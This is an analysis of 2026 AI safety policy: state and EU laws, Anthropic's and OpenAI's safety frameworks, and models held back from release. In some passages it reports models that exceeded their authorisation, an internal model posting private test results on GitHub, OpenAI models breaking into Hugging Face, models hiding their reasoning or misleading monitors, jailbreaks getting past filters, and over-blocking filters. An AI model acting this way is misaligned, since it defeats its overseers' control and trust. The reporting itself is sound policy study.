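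Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state revised it the following spring to bring it close to SB 53. The revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law drops that ban and lowers the maximum fines.

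| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk |
| Who sees the safety results at release | The public | The public | Mainly the regulator |
| Must the company run evaluations? | Those in its own framework | Those in its own framework | Yes, by law |
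| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Illinois has passed a similar law that adds independent audits, which could help where publication alone can't. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have examined the autonomy tests behind its interpretation of the framework. As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, the result could depend on who chooses the auditor. If auditors can check only whether a company followed its own framework, they would also have to accept a weak framework as the standard.

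### Whether the duty rewards weak promises

Critics object that a law against companies breaking their own rules encourages them to write rules they can't break. The Midas Project raised a related concern when it complained that companies write their own standards. A prosecutor can identify a violation more easily when a framework specifies a date, a test and a pass mark than when it is full of qualifications such as "where appropriate".

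The objection is easier to test with a simple model. Suppose that making a specific promise brings a company a benefit *v*, because customers, staff or regulators trust it more. Keeping the promise costs *k*. If the company breaks it, the penalty it expects is *q* × *F*, where *q* is the chance that a regulator proves the breach and *F* is the fine. The company compares

- keeping the promise: *v* − *k*;
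- breaking it: *v* − *q* × *F*;
- never making it: 0.

A voluntary promise carries no fine, so if nobody can see whether the company kept it, the company does best to make the promise and break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise brings a benefit of $3 million and costs $5 million to keep. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 50% chance that a violation is proved, the expected penalty is $0.5 million, so the company gains $2.5 million by breaking the promise. A fine of $20 million would raise the expected penalty to $10 million. The company would then drop the promise, since it would lose $2 million by keeping it and $7 million by breaking it.

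The objection is right about this company, and a larger fine makes the problem worse. But the company would have broken the promise anyway, so when it drops the promise, users lose no protection they actually had and stop relying on a false assurance. If the promise were worth $6 million to the company, the same large fine would make it keep the promise, for a gain of $1 million. Enforcement therefore works when others value a specific commitment enough to cover the cost of keeping it. Otherwise, it mostly leads companies not to make the promise.

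The objection is stronger for promises that a company intends to keep but might break by accident, which the model leaves out. A lawyer who fears that a late test will count as a violation may advise the company to delete a deadline, even though its staff would have met it nine times out of ten.

The evidence so far can't show how often this happens. In April 2025, OpenAI promised outside evaluation only when it was "available and feasible". SB 53 was still a bill then, so OpenAI was not yet under such a duty, though it may have expected one. OpenAI's November 2026 statement that decisions "may be reviewed" with its advisory group came after the law took effect, but companies had other reasons to revise their frameworks that year, including what their rivals were doing. A researcher could compare how specific frameworks were before and after January 2026, both for large developers and for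 those too small to fall under the duty. If only the large developers' frameworks became less specific, that would support the critics.

SB 53 puts some limits on how empty a framework can be. A company must address all ten subjects, so it can't leave out thresholds or internal use, and the public can see when it weakens a rule. But it can still describe a poor approach to every subject and then follow it. The EU's duty to evaluate models and reduce their risks partly addresses this problem, because a company can't remove that duty by editing its own policy. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky releases would have done something similar, although people might have argued over "unreasonable" as much as they did over OpenAI's ambiguous sentence.

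A smaller amendment to SB 53 would require a company to publish any material change to its framework before relying on it. The law now allows 30 days to publish the change and the reason for it, so a company could relax a rule, release a model that the old rule would have held back, and publish its justification four weeks later. Earlier publication would at least let outsiders object while the release was still undecided.

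## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A company can weaken its safety framework without breaking it, by publishing a new version. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Its main reason was that a company that pauses alone may do no good, or even cause harm, if its rivals carry on. OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. Whether such promises keep companies careful depends on their wording, especially what they require when a company can't tell how careful its rivals are.

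### A rule that tied releases to safeguards

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards required at each level of ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

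Anthropic's rule could work as a commitment device because it gave more people a reason to want the safety work done. In the earlier example of two labs racing, a lab could win the prize for releasing first by skipping its checks. Under the rule, Anthropic could win that prize only if it finished the safeguards, so even an executive who cared only about the launch had a reason to give the safeguards team more staff.

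The rule depended on Anthropic's willingness to apply it, because the company measured its own models, judged its own safeguards and could amend the policy. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions also allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped its rivals would copy the policy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

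He explains the mechanism in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media. He also admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, it speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

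OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts in February 2025.

The order in which companies published their policies fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also pressing companies to write them. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and the February 2025 frameworks appeared just as the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul fell due. That deadline explains the timing better than recruitment does. Anthropic may still have influenced what governments asked for. GovAI considers such frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

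It is harder to show that rivals copied careful testing than that they copied published policies. Job candidates can see whether a company has a published policy but not how long its testers had with the last model, so competition for staff should spread policies more readily than careful testing. Google already had a safety framework when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and xAI had a draft of one when it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

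### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

The best evidence for the original rule is the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

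Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months earlier. To prevent misuse, it planned four layers:

- access controls, with looser limits for vetted users such as safety testers;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check requests and answers as the model writes them;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
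- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and quickly retraining the classifiers against them.

To protect the weights, it planned to require several people to approve access, grant access only temporarily, and plant fake weights as bait for thieves. By the launch, it was also limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes a very large file slow to steal.

Several facts suggest that the threshold drove this work. Anthropic linked the plans to the threshold well before it had a model that might cross it. On the day it launched Opus 4, it also released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, without the ASL-3 safeguards, so it was following the threshold rather than adding filters to every model it sold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also counts the policy's effect as a "forcing function" among its past successes. This is the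 company's opinion of its own policy, but the same document explains why it gave up part of the old rule, so it had little reason to exaggerate the rule's benefits.

No public record shows that Anthropic had to delay Opus 4 until its safeguards were ready, or that managers moved staff to finish them in time. Such a record would be much stronger evidence that the rule had an effect. Anthropic might have built the filters even without the rule, since an attack by someone who had used its model would have been a disaster for the company.

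On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. The timing drew criticism because it looked as if Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

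Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using the model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, though a successful thief would have a copy with no filters and could pass it on. The timing is harder to defend, because the argument didn't depend on anything learned in May. Anthropic could have made the change months earlier, when outsiders had time to object. Still, the edit suggests that the company took the rule seriously, since it wouldn't have needed to amend a standard it was prepared to ignore.

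Two earlier changes had also given Anthropic more flexibility. In October 2024 it replaced specific ASL-3 requirements with broader descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. Without the March change, it would have had to publish its ASL-4 tests when it launched Opus 4.

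### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some promises in the new policy still don't depend on rivals. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. The promises to delay a model are in an appendix on competitors. The table gives the appendix's conditions as of version 3.4, from July 2026.

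| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying if needed |
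| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To "make a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" has a narrow meaning here. It covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

The table has no row for a rival that is close behind and careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation, although the economic models predict that it creates the strongest pressure to cut safety work. Anthropic also makes no promise for cases where it doesn't know how careful its rivals are. It expects such cases to be common, since it writes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

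In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and under the policy it will now "strongly consider" doing so. A cautious executive could therefore still choose to pause, but a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model can't rely on Anthropic to do so.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the newest models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing (quoted in Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*).

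Kaplan's version is too strong, because in Gan's main scenario a lab that slows down alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe, though by much less than a rule covering all labs would.

Anthropic's argument also applies better to long pauses in research than to short delays before release. A lab that stopped training models for two years might well have little to teach others about the newest ones, but a lab that holds a finished model for three weeks to complete an evaluation can keep studying it meanwhile and loses mainly sales.

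Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the new version among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its support for SB 53, very aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delayed release of Claude Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that these were large sacrifices but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

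Both men can be right. Past sacrifices are evidence that the present managers care about safety, while a binding promise is useful when those managers come under more pressure than before or are replaced. Anthropic did add one protection for such moments. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

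In place of the old rule, Anthropic relies partly on a public list of goals with target dates, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, after the company had compared its automated system with five months of bounty results. A dated public goal can evidently get work finished early, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and missing the goal would not have required it to delay a release.

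### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it rewrote in August 2026, allowed the company to adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to announce the adjustment, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

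The last of these limits makes a downward spiral between two companies less likely. Suppose both have the clause, and both have safeguards rated 8 out of 10. If the first drops to 4, the second is allowed to drop to 5. The first can't then use the clause to go lower, because its only rival has stronger safeguards than it does. A third developer with no safeguards would be more dangerous, since both companies could cite it to justify large cuts to their own.

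Whether weaker safeguards increase overall risk depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest filters, so if an equally capable model with weak filters is already available, weakening the filters on a second one may add little risk. Models that escape their developers' control are different, because the damage from each one adds to the total. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that did not reduce the need for protection from other labs' models. A rival's carelessness is therefore a fair reason to reconsider some misuse filters, but a poor reason for a company to relax controls on what its own models can do.

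OpenAI's clause applied even when the company didn't know what its rivals were doing, while Anthropic's appendix doesn't require a delay in that situation. OpenAI had to keep its safeguards until it had confirmed that a rival was careless. Anthropic has to delay a highly capable model only if it has good evidence that no rival is close or that all of them are careful. The two commitments also cover different things, because the appendix concerns delays for much more capable models, and Anthropic plans to keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards unconditionally.

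### Two companies and three kinds of promise

The payoffs in the first section show the effect of making a safety commitment depend on what a rival does. Each company gets 3 if both finish their evaluations and 2 if both cut them short. If only one cuts them short, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Suppose that one company, A, makes a promise that the other, B, believes.

| A's promise | B earns by finishing | B earns by cutting short | What B does |
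|---|---|---|---|
| None, so A cuts its evaluations short | 1 | 2 | Cuts short |
| To finish whatever B does | 3 | 4 | Cuts short |
| To finish only if B does, when A always notices | 3 | 2 | Finishes |
| To finish only if B does, when A notices a quarter of the time | 3 | 3.5 | Cuts short |

The unconditional promise makes A careful but gives B no new reason to be, and A's payoff is only 1. Anthropic made this complaint about its old rule. The promise would influence B only if B's payoff from cutting its safety work short while A finished its own were less than 3.

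The conditional promise can make both companies careful, since B can no longer cut its evaluations short and expect A to finish. It works only if A is likely enough to notice in time to respond. With a chance *d* of noticing, B earns 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) by cutting short, so it finishes when

*d* ≥ ½.

If the payoff for cutting safety work short alone were 6, A would have to notice at least three-quarters of the time. Qi reaches a similar conclusion in a preliminary model of two firms choosing when to release. In that model, voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if they are public and each firm can detect when the other breaks them. He presents Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge as the predictable result of such a race. But the pledge could also survive in his model under the right conditions, so the decision alone is only weak evidence for the model.

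A also has an incentive to break its promise. Once B has finished, A earns 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it, so the penalty for breaking it must be greater than 1. SB 53 adds a small penalty by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. However, a company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in its framework is still following the framework, so the law doesn't protect against a loosely written condition.

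If both companies make conditional promises, the outcome depends on what each does when it has no evidence about the other. Suppose each promises to finish its evaluations only if it has strong evidence that the other will. If neither has such evidence, both cut their evaluations short and earn 2, although both were willing to finish. If each instead promises to finish unless it has strong evidence that the other did not, both finish and earn 3. But under the second kind of promise, a company that cheats in secret earns 4 at the other's expense until somebody finds out.

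Conditional promises can also fail by mistake. Suppose two companies start out careful, but each permanently abandons its promise once it believes the other has cheated, and each wrongly believes this after 5% of the other's releases. The chance that both are still keeping their promises after ten releases each is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they checked more thoroughly and were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the chance would be about 90%. The companies could also limit the damage from a false alarm by resuming their safety work when the rival does, or by relaxing it slightly instead of abandoning it.

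The condition is harder to meet when it depends on more companies. If a company will hold back only if all five of its rivals do, and each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the condition is met about a third of the time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, criticizes Anthropic's June 2026 slowdown pledge on similar grounds. The pledge applied only if every rival joined, and the post calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

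### The first test of the new conditions

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research became a practical question within months of the rewrite. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress in AI abilities. On 8 July 2026, in version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the definition to exclude cases where the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company said it wanted to identify the start of a self-reinforcing process, and that this had been hard to define.

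METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

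On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Forecasts are useful because, as Zinner explains, by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that caused it is already over. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

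The 2023 rule required a company to pause if it reached a new level without the matching safeguards. The present rule requires Anthropic to delay in only two of the situations listed in its appendix, and probably neither applies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. After the summer's break-ins, it would also struggle to find strong evidence that every competitor has the risk under control.

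On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, without making the delay conditional on any rival. The decision shows that a company can do more than its conditions require. But it is a weak signal to rivals because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training starts. In the example above, B can respond to A's restraint only if B can observe it.

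Amodei also argued that only a law would get every company to comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A law would turn the companies' separate conditional promises into a mutual one, and a regulator would check that they kept it. But it would bind only the companies in its jurisdiction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei puts that lead at six to twelve months. American companies could all hold back their models for a six-week evaluation without losing it, but if they had to wait for years, the argument that led Anthropic to drop its pledge would apply again.

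## Models held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept powerful models from the public while their rivals were selling theirs. These decisions are the best evidence that AI companies sometimes put safety work first, because a promise to wait proves little until a company gives up sales to keep it. Anthropic also took a model off the market in June, but only because the US government ordered it to.

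| Model | Who decided, and when | Who went without | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, 7 April | Everyone outside a chosen group of organisations | Nine weeks, until Anthropic sold a filtered model of the same class |
| Claude Fable 5 | The US government, 12 June | All users | 19 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 7 August | The public, and after launch most users who wanted its advanced cyber abilities | Several weeks for the model, longer for the cyber abilities |
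| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, 28 September | The public | Open-ended |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the newspaper Mint, Anthropic claims the model had already found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Much of the unfinished work fell to makers of widely used software, who needed time to repair these flaws before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic gave such organisations early access through Project Glasswing, including Apple, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic also needed filters so that ordinary customers could use a model this capable without getting its help with hacking.

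Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales and agreed to cover the first $100 million of Glasswing's usage. It could afford this because its annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, which made $100 million little more than a day's revenue. It also planned to charge the participants later, at five times the price of its previous best model.

The announcement was also good publicity. Anthropic had built and tested the model itself, and it stood to gain if people believed the model was far ahead of anything else. There was also a precedent for a false alarm. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year without any disaster. But Google, a competitor of Anthropic, joined Glasswing, and participants could try the model on their own code. The claim about the model's abilities therefore had some outside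 support, whatever Anthropic's motives for the delay.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter filters. When a customer asks about certain topics, such as hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic knew the filters would block some harmless requests and estimated that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

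Anthropic had therefore postponed part of its safety work, but it erred on the side of caution. It launched before the filters could precisely tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so customers had harmless requests blocked. The company refined the filters over the following months. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. If the new filters are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic claims, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

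### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

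The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to look for flaws in software. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known, and argues that other public models could find them too. Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

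Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted set of US organisations.

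The suspension shows how quickly a company can finish a safeguard when it can't sell the model without it, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic was willing to wait. The suspension also shows a weakness of that kind of pressure. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, its staff spent nearly three weeks on a small problem because the government had chosen it.

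### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold and because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It gave both reasons on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

The two reasons led to different delays. Because of the possible Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it told Axios that its Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. After the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the incident. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, extend its monitoring and raise its standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developer intends. The monitoring needed improvement because,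 according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened.

Larger training runs for future versions of Astra waited until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The evidence about what caused this delay is better than for any of the hurried releases described earlier. OpenAI changed its plans soon after a known event and published documents linking the change to that event. But it never published Astra's original release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the release was delayed. OpenAI also hasn't given a figure for the sales it lost.

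OpenAI also had a legal reason to slow down, because California could have fined it under SB 53 for continuing without the safeguards its framework required. That can explain the restrictions on Astra better than it explains the pause in training after the break-in, because the pause also covered other models. The break-in itself seems to have given OpenAI a separate reason to slow down.

At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to its testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. This let OpenAI sell Astra for most purposes before it could offer the riskiest abilities safely to everyone. Anthropic had done much the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Splitting a release this way means a lab loses fewer sales by being cautious, as long as the filters separating the two versions work.

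### GPT-6.1 Astra and a cheaper substitute

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work.

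Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A model that keeps trying is more useful to customers, but the same persistence may lead it to work around a restriction it should respect. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so in holding it back OpenAI gave up an improvement that buyers would have noticed.

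OpenAI still had to make the model stay within its limits without making it lazy again, and more testing would not have achieved that. The company had already run the evaluation that mattered, and the result changed its decision, as safety testing before a release is meant to do.

Just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol, a model close to Astra in ability at a lower cost. A substitute like this can make waiting much cheaper. In the first section's invented example, a week's delay cost a company $20 million, and the check it was waiting for saved it $5 million on average. If a second model kept 80% of the sales the company would otherwise lose, the delay would cost only $4 million, and waiting would leave the company $1 million better off on average. The substitute has to keep more than three-quarters of those sales for the company to gain by waiting.

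The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra without another model to sell. OpenAI may have planned to release Sol all along. Its internal sales forecasts would help to settle the question, particularly if they were made before the decision and covered both models. A substitute also helps only if it is safer than the model it replaces, because customers face the same risk from a model with the same fault.

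OpenAI's fallback version of GPT-4o served a similar purpose in 2024. Companies with several models at different stages should therefore find it easier to hold one back than a company that depends on a single launch, which has more to lose by waiting and may need outside pressure to do so.

### Safety findings and other motives

Safety findings explain the pattern of restrictions better than the other motives do. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld hacking abilities from most customers while selling the same models for other work. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault could have affected almost any task, and OpenAI held back the whole model. A company that wanted only publicity, or was short of computing power, would have had little reason to match its restrictions so closely to the danger. The other motives may still have made the companies more willing to wait.

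Publicity is most plausible as a motive for holding back Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced itself along with a list of famous partners. It is less plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, because The Wall Street Journal reported that decision first and OpenAI had to admit that its newest model had failed a safety standard. Still, executives from the leading companies were due to meet Donald Trump the next day, and having an example of restraint may have helped OpenAI.

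Computing limits could also make a company release a model to fewer people. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in most subscriptions for only a week and up to half of the weekly usage limit, so it was probably expensive to run. But a company that was merely short of computing power could have sold Mythos Preview to whoever paid most. Anthropic instead chose organisations that could repair software and let them use the model free at first. A computing shortage fits OpenAI's choice of GPT-6.1 Sol better, since a cheaper model can serve more customers with the same equipment.

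Legal exposure probably grew during the year. After June, every AI company knew that the federal government might take a model off the market within days of its launch, which made weak safeguards riskier for the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, too late to have caused any of the four decisions, though OpenAI may have feared such a suit since the break-in. No public document shows that lawyers decided whether to release a particular model.

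Stock listings give companies reasons both to hurry and to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for a listing in June. A company that is about to sell shares wants growing revenue and impressive products, but an accident just before the sale could ruin it. The companies also have large bills. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. It argues that investors who pay for this much equipment are betting on speed.

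Sceptics suspect that money explains some of the companies' caution. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that some people think rising computing costs gave both companies financial reasons to delay their listings. That could explain when they would sell shares, but not why OpenAI would give up revenue from a model it had already built.

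Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. But Amodei also published an essay calling for regulation that day, and some critics think such rules would favour established companies, so investors may have been responding to the essay. One day's price change is not enough to separate the effects of the delay and the essay, or to rule out unrelated news.

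### Models kept inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally to write code, run experiments and train its successor. The company keeps much of the model's benefit, so it loses less by delaying the release. Internal use also means that the delay protects people from only some of the dangers. Outsiders can't misuse the model, but it can still act without authorisation on the company's own systems and, as happened with Hugging Face, on other people's.

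OpenAI's account of the break-in supports this point. The company tested its production safeguards afterward and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, customers were better protected from these models than Hugging Face was from OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly concludes that misaligned models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use, compared with internal use. The report covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before Anthropic uses a model internally.

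Companies sometimes withdraw a model from their own staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI took the model down, improved the safeguards and then returned it to internal use. One employee welcomed the decision because it had slowed the company's research. But OpenAI seems to have told the public about the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, it celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics.

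California has few ways to check such decisions. A single science adviser reviews the summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state under SB 53. Legislators had planned to make these summaries public but dropped the idea after companies opposed it.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The report cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead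 of safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly.

The number of sources makes it likely that the worry is widespread, but the sources were anonymous, and their fears about what executives will do don't show what has happened. Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sworn testimony could supply details that the press reports lack.

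If the companies did keep their best models for themselves, they could keep racing in private. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate referred to a newer internal model than the one Anthropic was about to sell. A lab that delays a release for six weeks may therefore end the delay with a larger technical lead, even if it has lost some customers.

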